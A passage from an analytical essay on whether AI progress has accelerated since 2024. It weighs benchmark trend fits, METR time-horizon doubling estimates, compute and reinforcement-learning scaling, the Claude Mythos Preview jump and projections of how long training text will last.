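| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A pace that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | A pace that grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability on the date t₀ |

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, from September 2024, were the first.

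The test measures how well each curve would have forecast later scores. For the ECI, the analysts fitted every curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions missed the later scores. They then repeated this, adding one observation at a time, until the data ran out. Their main criterion, which they chose beforehand, was the error over the six months after each cutoff. They also prepared the data in four different ways. One version fills in the days between records, because more frequent model releases could otherwise look like faster progress. Finally, they dropped single observations, or a tenth of the period at a time, to see whether a different curve would rank first.

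Progress on three of the four measures had accelerated since 2023. Across those three, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for their predecessors. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But on each individual measure, several faster-than-linear curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine a growth rate.

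WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such work. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

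A new input would produce roughly two straight lines, because the pace of progress would change once and then stay steady. An exponential or a hyperbola on these scales would mean a pace that keeps rising, which is closer to self-sustaining acceleration. The result therefore favours the limited-inputs explanation, but only slightly, since the two lines fit only a little better than the other curves and steady growth is possible even with a good deal of feedback. The study could detect acceleration or a constant pace, but not an approaching ceiling, because the slowest of its eight curves is a straight line.

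The jump at the start of the reasoning era also helps explain why Epoch's first study placed the bend in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Even the latest date in the study's range falls before them. In Epoch AI's updated trends from September 2026, reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and other models by 6. The reasoning line starts almost five points above the other line and would cross it around February 2024 if extended backwards. Because the first study allowed a bend but no jump, its line had to turn upwards early to reach the right height by September 2024. The April date is therefore probably a product of the method.

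### How fast time horizons double

METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates are faster, but by different amounts. Epoch AI found a 40 per cent acceleration in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. Globaia, a site that charts AI trends, gives a doubling time of four months. The essay *METR Time Horizons* put growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

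These estimates depend heavily on the newest models, which METR can measure least well. In the data that Epoch used, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a horizon of 30 minutes, with an interval from 14 to 59 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from one hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The upper bound for Sonnet is about four times the lower bound, which is typical of the older models. For Opus 4.5 it is 11 times the lower bound, because METR had few tasks long enough to be difficult for the model.

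The two best estimates imply that horizons doubled every four months. Using the top of the Opus interval instead shortens the doubling time to 2.4 months, and using the bottom lengthens it to seven, the same as the old trend. This calculation is cruder than a fit through many models, but it shows how much one uncertain estimate at the end of a series can change the result.

An analyst could also cite the same model as a sign of acceleration or of steady progress, depending on the success rate chosen. Todd's spring 2026 essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compares two versions of the chart for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's horizon was about 14 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, slightly above the trend, and about one hour at 80 per cent, on the trend or a little below it.

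The longest task in the set took 30 hours, so the set could not measure longer horizons. The much longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 should narrow the uncertainty intervals for new models. But they also make it harder to compare new measurements with old ones, at the point where a change of slope would be most interesting.

### The index at the end of 2026

Progress on the ECI sped up in 2024, then held a steady pace from September 2024 to June 2026. In Epoch AI's September data, the record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, in June 2026.

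Progress then paused, but it later resumed. No model in the data beat Fable 5's score of 162.5 between 9 June and mid-August, when the data end, and by the start of September the trend line stood at 165. In its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, against a previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By 17 November, when Hong published the results of Epoch's office tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. The September trend had projected 168 for that week, with a 90 per cent interval of 164 to 174, so the new record was at the top of the expected range.

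Part of the surprise may come from a change in how the scores are calculated. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra 166 points, three fewer than the November figure. Between the two estimates, Epoch adopted a new statistical method, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes as giving better-justified estimates of uncertainty. If the new method explains the difference, it widened the gap between Astra and GPT-5, which Epoch fixes at 150, from 16 points to 19. Shrinking Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-5 in the same proportion would put Fable 5.2 at about 170 on the old scale, well inside the expected range.

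That conversion is a rough guess, and comparing the two November scores is safer. The five-point gap equals about four months of progress at the earlier pace. A jump of that size is notable, but o1 beat o1-mini by six points in December 2024 and the trend then continued as before.

The same data are mixed for Anthropic, where METR's assessment found that the pace had roughly doubled by October 2026. Anthropic's best score rose at about 14 points a year between October 2024 and November 2025, and at about 15 from then until Claude Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May 2026. But if the second period is extended by 12 days to include Fable 5, the rate is 23 points a year. The public evidence for a speed-up by that summer therefore depends on a single model. Some of Anthropic's later gain may also be catching up, since it was a few points behind the leaders in November 2025. Todd gives catching up as part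 of the explanation for the earlier jump with Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

### Why the shape settles so little

A short formula shows how closely a logistic curve follows an exponential before it flattens. If a quantity starts far below its ceiling K, and E is the exponential that it follows at first, then

y = E / (1 + E/K)

When the quantity has reached a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10 per cent below the exponential. If the ceiling were twice as high, it would be 5 per cent below. An analyst would need to measure capability to within a few per cent to tell the two ceilings apart at that stage. This is harder in practice because the analyst must estimate the growth rate from the same data, and a slightly slower exponential would account for most of the gap.

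When a quantity on a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling, it is exactly half what continued exponential growth would have produced. METR's uncertainty interval for a typical model runs from about half the best estimate to about twice it, so one reading at that point might not rule out continued exponential growth. More readings help less than independent ones would, because METR tests the models on many of the same tasks and any flaw in those tasks affects every reading.

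A hyperbola is hard to recognise for the opposite reason, because its distinctive part comes at the end. In the simplest case, y = b/(t₀ − t), the growth rate is one divided by the time left until the singularity at t₀. The rate is 10 per cent a year with ten years left, 11 per cent with nine, 20 per cent with five and 100 per cent with one. A fit to the early years therefore estimates t₀ from a tiny change in the growth rate, and small errors in the scores can move the estimated date by many years or leave the fit with no singularity.

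Whether growth looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that, when the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles about every four months. The same progress is therefore linear in ECI points and exponential in minutes. Epoch's study took logarithms of the time horizons first, so its "exponential" candidate for that measure is an exponential of an exponential in minutes.

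No scale is obviously the right one. The index has no natural unit. Time horizons do, but they might curve upwards even if the pace of research doesn't change. Todd reports a common expectation that a model able to plan and correct itself over several weeks will have most of the skills it needs for several months. If so, a hyperbolic time-horizon chart would be weak evidence of AI improving AI. One reader of the essay disagreed with that expectation, pointing out that a junior programmer who can finish a feature in a few weeks is not necessarily ready to run a project lasting years.

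Smoothly stretching a scale can turn a gentle curve into a straight line, but it can't remove a sharp corner or a jump. The finding that something changed in 2024 therefore depends less on the choice of scale than any claim about whether progress has been accelerating since. This holds only if the break was sharp, which is hard to establish from about a dozen noisy records.

Individual benchmarks also have ceilings, and their scores can accelerate sharply and then plateau even when underlying progress is steady. On Epoch AI's estimates of difficulty and slope, a model 15 ECI points below the difficulty of ARC-AGI should score about 4 per cent, a model level with it 50 per cent, and a model 15 points above it 96 per cent. At 14 points a year, those three models would arrive about 13 months apart. WeirdML has a shallower slope, so a rise from 20 to 80 per cent takes about two and a half years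 at the same pace, compared with 11 months on ARC-AGI.

The ECI has no maximum score, but it still depends on tests that the best models partly fail. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent, after adjustment. The rankings also depend on the mix of tests. Lee's separate scores put GPT-6 Astra at 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. A harder set of mathematics problems could therefore change which model leads the index, and by how much, even if the models stayed the same. Developers can also train towards particular benchmarks, in which case the index overstates what their models can do elsewhere.

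It is also hard to tell whether the newest scores reflect a one-off jump or a lasting change in slope. A laboratory that trains one unusually large model may achieve gains early that it would otherwise have made later, so the record jumps and then returns to its old pace. A stronger feedback loop could produce the same initial jump. Adding Fable 5.2's score of 174 to the 13 records behind Epoch's September trend would raise the fitted slope only from about 14.2 to 15.6 points a year, assuming the change of method made no difference.

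Scores after the November jump will be more informative than the jump itself. If the jump was a one-off and progress continues at 14 points a year, the best score should be about 181 in May 2027. If the pace has doubled, it should be about 188. Three months after the jump, the two paths are only 3.5 points apart, and Epoch's 90 per cent interval for a new record is almost 10 points wide. From September 2024 to June 2026 a new record came about every eight weeks, so six months should bring three or four more. That may be enough to detect a doubling of the pace, but probably not a rise of a quarter or a third.

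## How much of the surge more compute explains

If progress sped up because developers were using inputs faster, the increase should appear in records of those inputs. Compute is the input that outsiders can count best, so an analyst can start there. The analyst estimates how much capability the extra compute should have produced, subtracts that from the observed gain, and checks whether the remainder is growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that economists measure productivity in much the same way, as the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines don't account for.

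On the ECI, the sum is

yearly gain = k × ln(yearly growth factor of training compute) + remainder

Cunningham and colleagues put k at about 6.5, using a regression of models' scores on their training compute. If training compute grows 5x a year, that growth should add 6.5 × ln 5, or about 10.5 points a year. The index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, so the remainder after subtracting compute's contribution goes from −2.5 to +4.5. A negative remainder would mean that algorithms were getting worse until 2024, which is absurd, so k is probably too high. Newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so a regression on compute alone attributes to compute some of the gains that came from algorithms.

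The change in the remainder is more reliable than its size. If training compute grew at the same rate in both periods, it contributed the same number of points a year in both, whatever the true value of k, so the remainder rose by 7 points a year. With k at 6.5, training compute could explain the whole speed-up only if its growth had jumped from 5x a year to nearly 15x.

### Growth in compute

Public estimates show no such jump. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a single growth rate for the training compute of leading language models since 2020. The table lists this rate with Epoch's other estimates and two that Cunningham and colleagues collected, one for the world's total capacity and one for laboratory staff.

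| Input | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5x | Since 2020 |
| Length of their training runs | 1.4x | Since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | About 6x, then 2.5x | 2023, then since 2024 |
| World's total AI computing capacity | 3.3x | 2026 estimate |
| Staff at leading laboratories | 2x to 3x | 2023 to 2025 |

The estimate for growth in training compute has a 90 per cent interval from 4x to 6x a year, which is far too narrow to contain a tripling of the growth rate. Higher spending accounts for most of the growth. On Epoch's dashboard, training costs rise 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49x a year, which multiply to 5.2x.

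Worldwide sales of computing power from new chips grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but much more slowly from 2024, just as AI progress sped up. Chips could still be a cause, because laboratories need time to install them and run experiments on them, and the surge of 2023 could easily have contributed to the progress of 2024 and 2025. The largest laboratories have also avoided the slowdown so far. Rising revenue and funding have let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world overall, according to Epoch AI.

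Final training runs use only a small part of a laboratory's compute. OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research and development compute for final runs in 2024 and 90 per cent for experiments, according to an Epoch estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. They report similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. Steady growth in the size of final runs is therefore weak evidence about the growth of research compute.

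The split also limits how much compute a laboratory can gain for experiments by taking it from final runs. Halving the share for final runs would raise experimental compute by less than 6 per cent, so experimental compute can grow quickly only if the laboratory's total compute does. Raising the share for final runs from 10 to 50 per cent, by contrast, would let the laboratory train a model with five times the compute without buying more chips, but it could not repeat that fivefold increase.

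### Where the figures run out

Since 2024, leading developers have published little about how much compute they use. Cunningham and colleagues call data on training compute since then scarce, and they found no data on how much laboratories spend on running models for research. The largest known run in Epoch's summary is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If training compute kept growing 5x a year, the largest runs of November 2026 would be about nine times as big. The claim that growth has held steady therefore depends partly on extrapolation for the models that set the latest records.

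The remainder is uncertain for other reasons too. Published estimates of yearly progress in algorithmic efficiency range from about 3x for pretraining to 10x for all stages of training combined. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates nearly tenfold, and that much of this "algorithmic" progress may come from better data.

Some of the progress left after subtracting the direct effect of extra compute may also be due to compute. Certain changes to a model's design save far more compute at large scale than at small scale, so a laboratory gets their full benefit only by training bigger models. Anyone who subtracts this way would credit that benefit to better algorithms, although it would have been much smaller without the extra compute.

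### Reinforcement learning's catch-up

Total training compute can grow steadily while the amount used for RL grows much faster. Before the first reasoning models, developers used only a tiny share of training compute for RL, and RL compute grew extraordinarily fast as they raised that share. They can't repeat that increase once RL uses half of all training compute.

Suppose that a laboratory's training compute grows 4x a year and that RL's share of it rises from 1 to 50 per cent over two years. Total compute grows 16-fold and the share grows 50-fold, so RL compute grows 800-fold, or about 28x a year. Pretraining compute still grows by about 2.8x a year. After those two years, RL's share can at most double again, so growth in RL compute soon falls back to 4x a year. If every doubling of RL compute brings the same gain, the yearly gain from RL then drops by almost 60 per cent.

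Total training compute follows its usual trend over those two years, so the subtraction test would count the whole effect of the extra RL as a growing remainder, even though the laboratory was only using up a stock. This is the main reason a growing remainder isn't proof of feedback.

At least one developer, xAI, has already completed the shift, disclosing that it used about as much compute for Grok 4's RL as for its pretraining. The scores also fit this explanation, since reasoning models started higher than their predecessors and improved faster. But Epoch AI cautions that laboratories made several changes within the same few months. They also let models use more compute while answering, and the models began to write out long chains of reasoning. Inference compute can also grow very quickly from a low base, with the added drawback that someone has to pay for it every time the model runs.

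The early-2026 forecast made this argument testable by predicting that growth in time horizons would slow once RL took up a sizable share of compute, returning by 2027 to the older pace of one doubling every seven months. Two years at the faster pace would still leave horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied, equivalent to about two extra years of progress at the old pace. According to the forecast, the opposite could also happen if models became useful enough to speed up research inside AI companies.

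The slowdown has not appeared so far. According to Globaia, the time horizon in METR's data reached roughly 17 hours in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached four hours and 49 minutes in November 2025, and doubling every seven months from there would have given about seven and a half hours by April. METR's uncertainty about both measurements is very wide, and its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. But the ECI also kept its pace until June 2026, and the record of that November was at the top of the range that the earlier trend predicted. Kinniment and colleagues still described the capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly that month.

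The forecast extends through 2027, so it could still come true. But if other laboratories brought RL up to half of their training compute at about the same time as xAI, most of the one-off gain should have faded by mid-2026. Either they moved more slowly than xAI, or something else must have taken over as RL's growth slowed, such as a new input, better RL methods or help from AI.

### How quickly reinforcement learning saturates

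Catch-up would matter less if RL went on producing large gains at ordinary growth rates. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour). They trained language models by RL with many variations of the method, tested them on problems held back from training, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each run:

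pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL and A is the ceiling. C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute that delivers half of the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. When B is 1, ten times C_mid delivers 91 per cent of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase raises that only to 99 per cent.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best variations into one recipe and extended a single run to 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve they had fitted to the earlier part of the run closely predicted the later results. Many of the details developers argue over changed how fast a run approached its ceiling but hardly affected the ceiling.

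Larger models and models that could reason at greater length had higher ceilings, though. A pass rate also can't exceed 100 per cent, so any run on a fixed set of problems must flatten eventually. The experiments therefore show how one model's gains run out on one set of problems. A laboratory can raise the ceiling by training a bigger model or writing harder problems, but both use more inputs.

*How Far Can Reasoning Models Scale?* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2025) looked at the supply of compute instead. OpenAI had indicated that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which came out a few months earlier. Josh You argued that if developers kept up anything like that rate, RL compute would catch up with that of the largest training runs within about a year and then grow only as fast as theirs, at roughly 4x a year.

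In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord compared OpenAI's published charts for o1 and estimated that raising its score on a mathematics contest from 20 to 80 per cent took about 100 times as much inference compute, or about 10,000 times as much RL compute. He estimated that developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, but another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million.

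Ord's ratio comes from a single model and a single contest, so it may not apply to newer methods. If it is roughly right, the end of catch-up matters a lot, because a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute takes less than three years when compute grows 28x a year, but more than six and a half years at 4x. Public experiments on today's leading models might settle this, but Cunningham and colleagues noted in September 2026 that scaling laws for RL remain largely unpublished.

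### Which came first

Growth models predict that AI should become useful to researchers before feedback from AI improving AI speeds up progress. The 2024 speedup doesn't fit that order, because the best evidence that AI substantially helped researchers comes from later.

A METR trial found that early-2025 models slowed down experienced open-source developers. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models appear to speed developers up materially, although the trial had become unreliable, partly because some developers would no longer take part when they might have to work without AI on tasks where it helps. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026. METR suspects that these figures are too high. Even at face value, the March 2025 figure implies only a modest benefit about a year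 after the 2024 speed-up began.

An explanation based on inputs fits the timing better, since chip sales surged in 2023 and developers expanded RL in 2024. However, an AI system can contribute to its successor without making any researcher more productive, for example by grading answers or writing worked solutions for the next model to learn from. Surveys and trials of productivity would miss that kind of feedback. A theory based on such feedback would still have to explain why progress changed pace in 2024.

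By 2026 AI was helping with research, so the timing of newer gains doesn't rule out AI improving AI as a cause. Explaining those gains requires a closer look at what went into each model.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, scored well above the company's previous trend on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to the method notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. To detect acceleration, Anthropic split the trend at an earlier model, fitted a line to each part, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

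With the split at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the split at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. Both ratios come from the same new model, Mythos Preview. The higher one relies on a line covering only the two months after Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, that line would have been about half as steep.

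An unusually large model is the simplest explanation. Todd suggests that the jump may have come from an increase in training compute too large to sustain, and takes the model's roughly five times higher price as a sign that it is roughly five times larger. With the value of k from the subtraction test, five times the compute would add about 10.5 points. At 67.4 points a year, scores would rise about 11 points in two months. The method is less precise than this close match suggests, because k is probably too high and Anthropic's scale differs from Epoch's. On the other hand, developers usually train larger models on more data, which would have raised the compute by more than a factor of five.

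Outside observers have guessed that Mythos Preview took about 10²⁷ operations to train, twice as many as Grok 4 nine months earlier. That growth is no faster than the industry's trend. Mythos Preview could still have been a large increase in training compute for Anthropic, whose earlier models may have used much less. A laboratory can make one such increase by shifting compute from experiments to a final training run.

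Anthropic ruled out feedback as the main cause. It said it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research, and that it had interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI had not helped them significantly. It withheld the details as sensitive, so outsiders can't judge how much of the improvement came from a new idea and how much from scale. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the old trend. This fits the idea that size gave Mythos Preview its lead, but it is weaker evidence against feedback, because Mythos Preview had little time to help with Opus 4.7.

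Later results are harder to attribute to one big model. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models alone might show a single step at Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise at its old pace, but argues that its unreleased models rule this out. If progress had returned to its old pace after the step, newer models should have pulled the estimated acceleration down. Instead the estimate went from about 1.7x in an Anthropic system card to 1.9x in METR's assessment, mainly because METR included newer internal models. METR's interval runs from 1.5x to 2.8x, so the rise itself means little, and the evidence against a single step is that the estimate did not fall. However, according to an article in Scheme cited by Globaia, the data are equally consistent with a single jump and with feedback.

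METR also checked whether training compute had started to grow faster. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident this does not explain the acceleration, and that it tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

That leaves the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

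software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the productivity of researchers while research compute stays the same, progress becomes 2^0.55, or 1.46 times, as fast. But the researchers now have twice as many ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to expand its compute for experiments. If it doubles that compute, progress becomes twice as fast, with labour accounting for 55 per cent of the speed-up and compute for 45 per cent. Applying this split to METR's figure cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80 per cent to 44 per cent.

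The calculation assumes that Anthropic could expand its experiments as fast as its researchers' productivity rose. If chips were scarce or expensive, research compute would have grown less and AI would explain more of the surge. The two estimates also differ partly in how they attribute gains from the extra compute, much of which may have been worth buying only because AI had made researchers faster. The distinction between compute and AI still matters for how long the faster pace can last. In Tadepalli's model, a company that doubled its researchers' productivity but could get no more chips for experiments would speed up by 46 per cent instead of 100. No public figure shows how fast Anthropic's research compute grew.

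## Whether training data is running out

Of all the inputs to AI, human writing looks most like one that could run out. Developers can buy more chips every year, but people write new text at much the same rate whatever AI companies spend. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at 3 per cent a year, while training compute for leading models grows about fivefold a year.

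But AI models also produce text. If training on that text can improve later models, the shortage of human text matters much less, and using AI-written text in this way is an example of AI improving AI.

### Counting the usable text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate of the stock of text in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, heavily revised in 2024). They count text in tokens, the word fragments a model reads, each worth about 0.8 English words. They estimate that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each of these numbers, gives a median of 510 trillion and a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

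Much of that text is junk. Filtering experiments suggested that developers can use 10 to 40 per cent of it, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. But a model can learn from the same page more than once, and Villalobos and colleagues assumed that repetition makes a body of text worth about three to five times its size. If 20 per cent is usable and repetition makes it worth four times its size, 510 trillion tokens become about 400 trillion. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, puts the usable stock at about 300 trillion, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

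The headline figure of 300 trillion tokens already includes repetition. The distinct text is closer to 100 trillion tokens, read several times, so increasing the 300 trillion to account for repetition would count the same gain twice.

On the demand side, the largest training sets of 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4x a year. At that pace the stock lasts 3.9 years. Villalobos and colleagues averaged this trend with a projection based on compute. Training a model with N parameters (its adjustable numbers) on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and a fixed amount of compute produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D/20 for N gives

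D = √(20C/6)

where C is training compute. The need for text therefore grows only with the square root of compute. The combined projection has developers using the full stock in 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032. Because use grows exponentially, going from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens delays the date by only 2.6 years.

The date also depends on how developers train. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so many developers "overtrain" by giving a smaller model more text than the 20-to-one ratio calls for. At five times the recommended ratio, the same compute uses √5, or 2.2, times as much text, and the stock runs out about a year sooner. Meta overtrained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 by a factor of ten. Epoch AI calculated that a developer seeking the most profit might overtrain by a factor of up to 100, which would have used up the stock by 2025.

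Running out of text would not stop progress at once, because developers could still train larger models on the text they had. Epoch AI estimates that this could bring gains equal to those from at most a further hundredfold increase in compute, split as usual between larger models and more text. At 5x growth a year, compute would increase that much in less than three years.

Other sources of human text would help less than their size suggests. Social media and private messages might bring the raw total to 3,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and training on private messages would gravely violate privacy. Paying ten million people to type full-time would produce only about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

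### "Peak data" and its critics

The 2022 version of the forecast predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It was wrong because the usable stock was much larger than estimated. Researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than a curated collection of books and papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also found that training on the same text more than once works, which raised it by another factor of two to five. Estimates of a limited input can evidently grow quickly when people get better at using it.

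Many people still took the revised forecast as a warning. Tamay Besiroglu, one of its authors, compared the use of human text to a "literal gold rush" in Fortune (2024). That December, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, called training data "the fossil fuel of AI" and predicted the end of pretraining as people knew it. According to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, he expected agents and synthetic data (data that models produce) to come next. Elon Musk went further in early 2025 and claimed that AI had exhausted all human data.

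OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* rejected the idea that training data is running out, noting that almost all leading models had relied on the public web. A related claim was that pretraining gains had levelled off at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* responded that pretraining is only one part of building a model.

Musk's claim was almost certainly false for text in general. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in April 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, which is well short of even the distinct text in the estimate. His claim could have been closer to the truth for the very best text. Sutskever's prediction is harder to judge, because reinforcement learning became a much larger part of training but developers did not stop pretraining.

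The forecast has held up reasonably well. Llama 3, from April 2024, used 15 trillion tokens, and growth of 2.4x a year would bring that to 36 trillion a year later, which is what Qwen3 used. Leading American developers no longer publish such figures, but a rough estimate is possible. If the largest training runs have grown 5x a year since Grok 4 and half their compute still goes to pretraining, the square-root formula implies about 90 trillion tokens in November 2026. Tenfold overtraining raises this to about 270 trillion. A leading developer could therefore be using between under a third and nearly all of the central estimate of the data stock.

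There are already signs of scarcity, mostly outside general English text. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of web content, and that Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. The market for purpose-made data is also growing quickly. The journalist 姚 (2026) reports in *大模型竞争进入下半场* that Snorkel AI, which now sells finished training sets built with specialists, tripled its valuation in a year to more than $3.5 billion.

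AI progress has not slowed, despite concerns that training data is running out. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Stanford study that found that scaling was hitting limits, but the study appeared in November, the same month the Epoch Capabilities Index reached a new record. Either text is not yet scarce enough to matter much, or developers have found ways around the shortage.

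### Stretching a fixed stock

Developers who run short of new text can train on the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters to measure how much repetition helps. One model made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its prediction error on unseen text was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of an identical model trained on 178 billion tokens of unrepeated text.

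They summarised the runs with a formula for effective data:

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text and 16 passes about 10.5 times, but no number of passes is worth more than 16 times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises the practical lesson as almost no loss of value up to four passes, useful gains up to about 16, and no gains after 40.

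The 2023 formula can't account for the harm that repetition can do. A model trained too many times on the same text memorises it and gets worse at predicting new text, a failure called overfitting. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this damage grows faster than the number of passes and starts sooner in larger models. With 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of compute, the formula recommends a 950-million-parameter model and seven passes, but a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three passes did clearly better.

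*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) also found that larger models gain less from repetition. In its fitted formula, with 20 distinct tokens per parameter, unlimited repetition is worth about five times the original text to a 600-million-parameter model, but only about 1.5 times to a 100-billion-parameter model. If that were right, the threefold-to-fivefold allowance in the stock estimate would be far too generous for leading models. But the largest model in the study had 600 million parameters, so the figure for 100 billion is a very long extrapolation. The direction of the effect is also in dispute. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) cites a study in which the best number of repetitions rose slightly with model size.

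Kim and colleagues asked how good a model anyone can train from a fixed body of text if compute is unlimited. They used 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, both extra passes over the text and extra parameters eventually made the model worse. They then raised weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling a model's parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising, to 30 times its usual strength. With this change, results kept improving as models grew, with 16 passes best for the smaller models and eight for the larger.

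Kim and colleagues got better results still with an ensemble: they trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, so that each could pick up patterns the others had missed. They also showed that a developer need not run the whole ensemble afterwards. A single 300-million-parameter model, trained partly on text that eight such models had generated, kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage.

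Several groups have since built on this. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that ten 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on 100 million tokens matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had another model rephrase each document up to 32 times, then joined the versions or inserted explanations to make one very long document. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on extra copies of the text with random words hidden.

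| Method | Compared with | Distinct tokens | Equivalent increase in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | Best ordinary repetition | 200 million | 2.3x |
| The same plus unlimited ensembles (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | Best ordinary repetition | 200 million | 5.2x |
| Five 1.4-billion-parameter models, actually trained (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | Best ordinary repetition | 200 million | 3.75x |
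| Ensemble of ten models (Q Labs) | Standard training | 100 million | 10x |
| 32 rephrasings per document (Kim and colleagues, 2026) | Repetition with strong weight decay | 200 million | 1.5x |
| Long documents with inserted explanations (Kim and colleagues, 2026) | Repetition with strong weight decay | 200 million | 1.8x |
| Hidden words (Xu and colleagues) | Repetition with strong weight decay | 200 to 400 million | 1.3x |

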